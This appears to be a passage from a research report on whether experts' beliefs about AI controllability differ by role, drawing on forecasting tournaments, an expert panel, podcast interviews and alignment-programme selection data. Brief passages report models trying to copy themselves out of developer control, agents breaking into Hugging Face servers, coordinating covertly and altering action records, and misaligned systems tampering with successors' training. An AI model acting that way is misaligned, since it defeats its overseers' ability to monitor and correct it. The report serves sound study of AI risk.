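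The concerned group put the probability of powerful AI arriving at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. Powerful AI was defined as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough figure for the risk if such AI exists, which is about 23% (0.20/0.88) for the concerned group and about 0.13% (0.0012/0.90) for the sceptics. The concerned group's figure is still about 170 times the sceptics' figure, so different expectations about whether AI this powerful will arrive explain almost none of the disagreement.

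Capability still mattered beyond that point. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans was four centuries later than the concerned group's. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond to danger. Control depends mainly on how often such goals develop and how well society responds.

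The groups came closest to agreeing on the thousand-year question, though it covered a broader set of harms, including misuse and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The typical sceptic put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, which is still a substantial risk. The sceptics mostly expected any disaster to come later, which would leave more time to learn how to prevent it.

#### What each side said would change its mind

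Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics' best cruxes were about whether people would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded most of the sceptics, but real demonstrations could change their minds.

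Both sides thought it mattered whether METR, the evaluation organisation, or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not happen, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without the dangerous abilities appearing.

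Even so, this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for the median pair of opponents. To calculate such figures, the team needed each person's probability for the crux and two estimates of catastrophe, one for each answer. In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a person whose estimate is 25% thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

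0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Resolving a crux can therefore change one person's view greatly and still leave two people far apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, and the concerned group's estimate would presumably rise too.

The Singapore Consensus reports that models have since tried, in controlled experiments, to copy themselves out of their developers' control. This is closer to what the sceptics asked for than most of the evidence available in 2023, but an attempt in an experiment falls short of the demonstrated ability described in the question.

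Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the deadlock meant. One argued that a long theoretical argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. Another thought the concerned group had to argue in many steps because they were predicting a break with history, while the sceptics could simply point out that nothing like it had happened before. The first argument would be stronger if the sceptics' records covered events like this one, but superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due within a year or two.

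### A panel that compares expert roles

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of the Institute's largest project on AI, a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and asks experts directly about their field of work. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The survey also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations.

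Most questions covered AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects on society. The four kinds of expert gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

Murphy and colleagues describe the 32 significant results as similar to what chance would produce. That number is somewhat high, since chance alone would give about 20. But the same people answered many related questions, so one unusual group of respondents could produce several significant results at once. A few small differences between roles may be real, but there is no sign of a consistent one.

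With 76 people in each group, the comparison can also miss modest differences, because the two averages must differ by about a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. "Industry" is again a mixed category. Only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Murphy and colleagues do not say how many of those 20 trained models. People at leading AI companies were also less likely to join, and made up 18% of the original invitation list but 8% of respondents. Giving those who did respond more weight to correct for this did not change the main results.

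The result seems to conflict with the 2025 interviews, in which company researchers were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research. But the panel's industry group was much broader, and few of the panel's questions were about that path. Both results could be right if the people who build frontier models differ from academics but people in the wider industry do not.

#### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

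Role explains little of the variation in forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. For many questions, they asked experts for a range as well as a best guess. For example, an expert might expect AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030 but see a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9% and the same chance that it would be above 28%.

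They turned each person's range into a probability distribution, pooled the distributions and split the variance of the result:

total variance = variance of the experts' average forecasts + average of the experts' own variances

Suppose one expert expects a value of 10 and another expects 20, each with a standard deviation of 5. Their forecasts are each 5 away from the joint average of 15, so the variance between them is 5², or 25. Each expert's own variance is also 25. The total variance is 50, half from disagreement between the experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

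Role can account for at most the 51% of the variation that comes from disagreement between experts, because an expert's own uncertainty cannot be a difference between roles. The group comparisons show that nearly all of this disagreement is between people in the same line of work, rather than between, say, computer scientists and economists. If two equally large groups differed by 0.3 standard deviations in their average forecasts, about the largest gap the panel might miss, that difference would account for roughly 2% of the disagreement and 1% of the total variation.

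This result concerns AI capability and its effects. The panel's first three rounds did not ask who would be able to correct or stop an advanced AI system, so people in different roles could disagree widely on that question without it appearing in these results.

#### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, was more closely related to control. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of people within five years. Experts gave two estimates, one assuming that AI had progressed slowly by 2030 and remained a capable assistant, and one assuming that it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

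| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress. Different expectations about progress can therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the sixfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters on the same kind of catastrophe in 2022.

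Fixing the level of progress makes these answers more useful than an ordinary existential risk estimate. But they still cover cases where people use AI as a weapon, and they exclude any loss of control that kills 10% of people or fewer. In the same round, forecasters considered a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters are not always the less worried group. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes, and either could happen with or without a loss of control.

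The Institute's summary compares experts with superforecasters and the public but does not divide the experts by role. The similar forecasts in the first three rounds make a large difference between roles less likely, though people who agree about how fast AI will progress can still disagree about what follows from it.

### Which group has been more accurate?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance.

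The experts were more accurate on AI. Both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters did so by much more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on three standard tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
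|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are not independent tests, because they all depend on how fast language models improved. Anyone who expected faster progress in general would have done better on every row.

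Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and experts were further off. This suggests that expecting change may have helped experts' AI forecasts as much as knowing the subject did.

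Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

Some other evidence suggests that specialists learn faster about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters were still guessing too low.

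#### The panel's forecasts and the events of 2026

The 339-person panel also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. The top score on those tiers was then 29%, and AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that in September 2026, about a year after the forecast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. The median expert had not expected a score that high by 2030, even on the easier tiers.

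The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. People had already solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

A 60% forecast is not wrong when the event happens, and it gets a fair Brier score of 0.16. The quarter of experts who gave more than 81% would score below 0.04, and the quarter who gave less than 30% would score above 0.49. But the question only covered whether the proof would arrive by the deadline, so these scores don't measure how early it came.

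The experts with high forecasts may have been right for the wrong reasons. They most often cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems, which was later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem, not the Riemann hypothesis.

No expert group has clearly been more accurate than the others in this record. Murphy and colleagues had not yet scored the four groups separately, but the groups' forecasts were so similar that they must have shared most of the error. The public did worse than the experts on FrontierMath, with a median forecast of 50%.

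### Why accuracy about capability is not accuracy about control

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. Even if experts have been better at predicting AI progress, that accuracy is little reason to trust their higher estimates of risk.

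Skill at predicting AI test scores may not carry over to predicting whether people will keep control of AI, because the two require different knowledge. To predict a test score, a person needs to know how quickly models are improving and how much companies will spend on them. To predict whether people will keep control, a person has to judge whether training gives a model the goals its developers intended, whether monitoring would catch a model that hid its behaviour, and whether a company would stop using a profitable system after a warning.

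Events also provide far less feedback on forecasts about control. In their final estimates, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and experts gave it 3%. If this doesn't happen, superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.62% and experts 97%, which would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. The Mathematical Olympiad result alone favoured the experts by a factor of 3.7, because they had given it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

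The estimates may also be unreliable. As described earlier, members of the public lowered theirs enormously when the Institute showed them examples of rare events. In 2024 Karger said the Institute had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters, so their estimates of small risks might also depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Forecasters who expected AI capabilities to improve slowly, and have since seen them improve rapidly, should raise their estimates of catastrophe even if they trust human control as much as before. The panel's experts likewise gave catastrophe a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

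To test beliefs about control, tournaments would need questions about it that can be answered within a few years. The METR question from the adversarial collaboration is one example. Forecasters could also predict how often companies' monitoring will miss an AI agent that breaks its instructions, or whether a developer will try and fail to shut down a system. These failures are smaller than the ones people fear most, and a group that predicted them well could still be wrong about much more capable systems. But such questions would give training engineers, alignment researchers and outside academics a track record of predictions about control, which none of the three groups has yet.

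## What do public debates show about roles?

In public debates about whether AI can be controlled, people with the same kind of job often take opposite sides, including the best-known professors and company leaders. On one popular podcast, guests from industry sounded more optimistic about AI than academics did, but that result covers every AI topic they discussed, from jobs to loneliness, not just control.

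### Mapping the arguments on a podcast

Lex Fridman has interviewed hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures at length since 2018, often about AI. A study of these interviews (September 2026 version) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises speakers stated or seemed to assume. Two models worked independently at each step, and a third reconciled their answers.

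Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 9,182 pairs in all, and kept the 7,526 pairs that no one person could hold without contradiction. Next they looked for conflicting premises. Finally, they judged whether settling one conflict would make the others disappear. A conflict that would remain if all the others were settled is a "root" disagreement, and one pair of speakers can have several.

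The models sorted premises into five kinds. The table shows how common each kind was in the arguments about existential risk and how often it was the source of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 39% | 19% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 11% | 26% |
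| Causal | Gradual progress lets developers add guardrails as they go | 29% | 40% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | 5% | 4% |
| Evaluative | The destruction of humanity would be bad | 17% | 11% |

Forecasts and causal claims made up 39% of the premises but 66% of the roots. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how AI will develop and what will follow, as did the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. Differences over values were less common, though the study may miss some because speakers rarely state their values on a podcast. In an earlier version of the study, the models inferred more than 90% of the evaluative premises.

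Speakers who were optimistic about extinction risk often had reasons other than confidence that humans could control AI. Ten argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and eight argued that the danger comes from people misusing AI. Only four relied on human oversight, off-switches and similar safeguards. Ten speakers on the other side argued that self-improving AI would escape human control.

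### What the study found about professions

The researchers also tested whether a guest's profession predicted their attitude. They classified guests by their main work at the time of the interview, with separate categories for industry leaders and industry technical staff. The technical staff category is the study's closest match to engineers who train models, though it isn't limited to people who train frontier models.

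The results are coefficients from a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an optimistic or pessimistic conclusion, relative to a neutral one, differ between professions. Academics are the reference group. For a male academic around the middle of the podcast's run, the estimated odds of a pessimistic conclusion over a neutral one are e^0.923, or about 2.5 to 1. The coefficient for technical staff is −0.610, which multiplies those odds by e^−0.610, or 0.54, to give about 1.4 to 1. The same calculation with the other coefficients gives the shares below.

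| Guest's profession | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 29% | 20% | 51% |
| Industry leader | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Technical staff in industry | 39% | 26% | 35% |

Academics were clearly the most pessimistic of these three groups, though guests from creative work and the media were even more pessimistic, at about 65%. Technical staff reached pessimistic conclusions significantly less often than academics, but the study found no significant difference in how often the two groups reached optimistic ones. Leaders reached optimistic conclusions significantly more often than academics. They also reached pessimistic ones significantly less often once the researchers controlled for topic.

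However, the regression pools 107 topics, including education, misinformation and artificial companions. An executive who expects AI tutors to help children therefore counts towards the optimism of industry leaders without saying anything about control. The interviews include 324 conclusions about alignment and control, of which 102 were optimistic and 164 pessimistic, but the study doesn't break these down by profession.

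The estimates also changed between versions. The earlier version analysed 1,130 conclusions and found industry executives no more optimistic than academics, with a coefficient of 0.003, compared with 0.413 in the later version. It estimated that technical staff were less pessimistic, but the difference was not significant. Lower pessimism in industry appears in both versions and fits the surveys, in which people in industry were slightly more hopeful than academics.

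### LeCun and Yampolskiy on whether control is possible

The study's main example compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety. Fridman interviewed both in 2024. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University.

LeCun argues that the risks of AI are manageable. He expects developers to reach superintelligence gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat and adding guardrails at each stage. In his view, the desire to dominate evolved in social species, and nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. Developers could give future systems explicit objectives, such as obeying humans. Engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, without first discovering a general principle of safety, and LeCun expects AI to follow the same course. If some systems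 do go rogue, he thinks people can use the many good ones against them.

One of LeCun's premises is that large language models are not controllable in the way that systems built around explicit objectives would be. His optimism is therefore partly about a kind of AI that the leading companies were not selling. Someone who expects language models to become superintelligent could accept this premise and become more worried.

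Yampolskiy argues that nobody can solve the problem of controlling AI in the long run, and compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. In his view, AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet people who want to misuse them. Guaranteeing their safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more. Mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code where nobody has checked. People can recover from most cybersecurity failures and try again, but they could not do so after an existential catastrophe.

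The study traces the two scientists' disagreement to three questions: whether AI will develop gradually enough for guardrails to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones in time, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies when the first failure could leave no chance to correct it. Four other conflicts, including the one between the jet engine and perpetual motion comparisons, depend on the first question.

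They also set different standards for success, since LeCun argues that people can manage the risk and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Both could be right. Suppose the chance of losing control permanently is 1% in the first year. If it stays at 1%, the chance of losing control at some point within a century is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If developers learn enough to halve the risk every year, the total risk never exceeds about 2%. Yampolskiy's conclusion would still hold because the risk isn't zero, but LeCun could fairly call it manageable. It is more useful to ask whether the yearly risk would fall as AI becomes more capable. LeCun's example of jet engines suggests that it would, but it might rise if systems can modify themselves, as in Yampolskiy's example.

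The earlier version of the study found only one root for the same pair, a factual conflict over whether AI can be controlled at all. The newer answer is more informative, but the change shows that the roots the study finds depend on its method as well as on what the speakers said.

LeCun and Yampolskiy are a poor example of a split between industry and academia. Both were professors, and LeCun was also a company scientist. Yampolskiy is both an outside academic and an alignment researcher, so no one can tell which role his pessimism represents.

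### Scientists with similar careers and different views

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, but LeCun remained unconvinced. Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely about the dangers. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, began to warn that people could lose control of AI systems with goals of their own, and has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI.

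Where Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have worked doesn't explain which of them agree about whether AI systems are controllable. Hinton and LeCun both spent about a decade working for large technology companies alongside their university careers, and they disagree. Bengio stayed mainly in academia and sides with Hinton. Three people are too few to show that roles have no effect, but they show that researchers with deep technical knowledge and similar careers can reach opposite views.

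Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control of AI. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It objects to treating AI as a separate species, whether in hopeful or frightening accounts of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect much human work to become the work of controlling it. They emphasise familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, rather than relying on a model's good intentions.

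They are confident partly because they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, since organisations adopt new technology slowly. Bengio thinks a much faster change is possible. Narayanan and Bengio could therefore agree about how hard it would be to control a vastly superhuman system that appeared next year, and still disagree about whether anyone needs to plan for one.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also discussed why it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. They suggested that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

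Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. They accept the phrase "loss of control" for such events. They describe the AI safety community as treating the incidents mainly as a crisis for alignment, which will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. They present their own position as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Two academics who consider AI a normal technology can thus take present failures of control seriously.

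### Statements that cross roles

The best-known joint warning is the Statement on AI Risk, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

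The signatures show that people in more than one role were concerned about extinction. They show less about whether the signers thought AI could be controlled, because the statement doesn't mention control and also covers extinction through deliberate misuse. It also gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with it.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI if AI systems take over AI research. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Thirteen of the 22 list a university affiliation and four list a company.

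The paper gives reasons why control could fail. As people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them. The problem of using AI to oversee other AI reliably is still unsolved, and recent models have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system could also tamper with the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a warning. In that incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a makeshift message board to coordinate, and tried to alter the records of their actions.

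The paper is also relevant to the first root of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, whether progress will be gradual. Its central quantity is r, the "returns to research effort". Once AI does all the research, better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. If r is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Developers would then have far less time to add guardrails at each stage, as LeCun proposes.

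Those estimates rest on limited data, and the authors acknowledge that computing power or slow experiments might prevent the acceleration. They agree only that people could lose control and that this possibility deserves urgent attention. They do not say it is likely, so a company scientist who trusts current methods and a professor who thinks control is nearly hopeless could both sign the statement.

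### Whether to keep control

In November 2026 leaders of frontier companies argued about a different question, whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will do so, and in many cases should. The argument, which resembles one for self-driving cars, is that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide would lead to more deaths.

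Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman called for people to keep agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Mills quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

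Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's reply did not address his previous remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

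Much of this dispute was about what people ought to do, so it reveals little about whether the participants think control is possible. Wang's remark fits both complete confidence that people can keep control and great fear that they will fail. Amodei and Altman addressed whether control is possible, and their answers were similar. Amodei warned that capabilities could grow beyond human control if AI builds its own successors with too little supervision. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could make decisions people no longer understand or control.

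An organization can hand over a decision without losing control. A hospital that lets an AI system choose drug doses keeps control as long as its doctors can overrule the system. But if the doctors later forget how to choose doses themselves, the hospital may be unable to take back the decision it voluntarily handed over, and so may passively lose control.

This matters for interpreting alignment researchers' forecasts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though only some who hold it think a handover would be good. A researcher who expects people to give up control willingly might answer a survey the same way as one who expects AI to seize it, even though the first may think the technical problem is solvable.

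### Why famous speakers cannot stand in for their professions

Podcast hosts and journalists look for people with something striking to say. Only 8% of the podcast conclusions about existential risk were neutral, compared with 20% across all AI topics. Researchers who are unsure whether AI can be controlled, or have never given it much thought, seldom appear in debates about it. Even if engineers and professors held the same range of views, a programme that invited one confident engineer and one alarmed professor would make the two professions seem to disagree.

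A few guests can also dominate the data. The study counts each conclusion separately, so a guest who draws ten conclusions about AI counts ten times as much as one who draws a single conclusion. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated the statistical uncertainty, but that doesn't make the guests typical of their colleagues. Later episodes also contained more pessimistic conclusions. If Fridman invited more executives in some years and more academics in others, part of an apparent difference between professions could come from when the guests were interviewed. The researchers adjusted for this by including the episode number in their model, which someone comparing a few memorable interviews can't do.

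Prominent people are also especially likely to have several roles at once. Dawn Song signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 as a vice president at Meta, and two months later co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. That paper lists Anton Korinek under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Anyone sorting the paper's authors into industry and academia would have to decide where these two belong, and a different decision would change the count even if their beliefs stayed the same.

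## Do people choose roles that fit what they already believe?

People's views about AI risk are linked to whether they get into one of the main training programmes for alignment researchers. There is less evidence on whether beliefs also steer people into or out of jobs training models at frontier companies. This kind of sorting can make beliefs differ widely between roles even if nobody changes their mind.

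### How sorting alone creates a gap

Suppose 1,000 students finish degrees in machine learning, and 200 of them doubt that people will be able to control advanced AI. One in ten of the doubters goes into alignment research, but only one in 200 of the other graduates does. The field gains 20 doubters and 4 others, so 83% of its new members are doubters. Among the 976 graduates who do other work, 180 are doubters, or 18%. A survey of the two groups would find a gap of 65 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their mind since graduation.

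The result depends on how much likelier doubters are to enter than everyone else:

odds of doubt in the field = odds of doubt among graduates × (doubters' entry rate ÷ others' entry rate)

If 10% of 200 doubters and 0.5% of 800 non-doubters enter a role, it gains 20 doubters and 4 non-doubters, or five doubters for each non-doubter. The 20-fold difference in entry rates can build up in stages. For example, doubters might be five times as likely to apply and, among applicants, four times as likely to be accepted.

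The share of doubters in the wider profession falls only from 20% to 18%, because the alignment field is so small. Surveys show a similar pattern, in which alignment researchers' views stand out and people in industry and academia think much alike. Exposure could also produce this pattern, so we need evidence about how people enter the field.

### Who gets into alignment research

MATS, the training programme that funded the 2025 interviews with company researchers, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. Applicants had to rank the risks of AI and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' later lists of preferred applicants.

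| Applicants, by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share on a mentor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The highest-scoring fifth of applicants made up about 34% of the people on mentors' lists, and the lowest-scoring fifth made up about 9%. Most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications, because low scorers seldom reached the final stage.

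High scorers may also have had stronger skills. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examined 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, and found that the risk-ranking score added no clearly detectable information to a score for skills. It might have added more among applicants who had already dropped out, but the analysis doesn't cover them.

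The score might instead measure familiarity with the field, since people who know it well can guess which order the assessors want. If so, applicants with more kinds of AI safety experience should also have been more likely to be listed by a mentor, but experience made little difference. When MATS compared a random applicant on a mentor's list with a random applicant on none, the listed applicant had the higher risk-ranking score about 65% of the time. The listed applicant had more kinds of experience 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. MATS thinks the count is a noisy measure, because it doesn't distinguish people who did one substantial programme from people who did three superficial ones.

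None of this directly measures beliefs about whether AI can be controlled. An applicant could rank loss of control as the greatest risk because it would do the most damage, and still expect people to prevent it. But MATS intends to select on motivation. It wants to know whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons", recommends keeping the ranking question, and cites an internal memo that argues for stricter filtering.

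MATS can also be more selective than it once was. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference. People who vouch for newcomers to their field may favour those who think as they do, even if they mean to judge only ability.

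### How people come to apply

Recruitment into AI safety starts long before people apply for a role. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping communities with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They argue that these communities have merged into one, which sustains itself because its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

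Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety papers in the evenings. They say that many people follow a similar path. If so, worry about whether AI can be controlled leads some people to become training engineers, and such jobs don't attract only people who trust that it can be. Some of the "deep believers" whom company researchers described to Field and colleagues may have taken their jobs because of this worry.

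Survey evidence suggests that student groups are an important influence on careers. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety then called Open Philanthropy. The funder asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to name the four strongest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. These figures probably overstate the influence of organised recruitment, because Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the recruiting organisations, and people who knew who was asking may have thought first of the programmes it funds.

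Asya, who works on the funder's recruitment grants, also collected accounts from people in the field. She chose them as examples of successful recruitment, so they can't establish how common each path is, but they do show that beliefs about control and capability can change at different times. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a non-profit, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, and the problem began to seem urgent as language models improved. He feared losing control years before his job at Redwood, but he acted on that fear only after he changed his mind about capability.

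The safety researchers in Field's survey differed from academics in how controllable they thought AI was and how soon they expected advanced AI. This suggests that people enter alignment research when they both doubt that AI can be controlled and expect advanced AI soon. People who are certain that control is impossible may stay out of the field, since they have little reason to spend a career on it.

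Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had a less settled view when he started. At university he expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". He says three internships then gave him a much stronger sense that something important was happening. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, became interested in the subject by arguing about it with friends in a student group at Oxford.

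Brewer's account shows how hard it can be to separate selection from exposure. Her friends influenced her before she had a job in the field, so a study of jobs would count her as already holding her beliefs when she started. A study that began when she joined the group might find that she changed her mind. She may hold her beliefs because of exposure in the group, even though selection into the job explains why she differs from people in other jobs.

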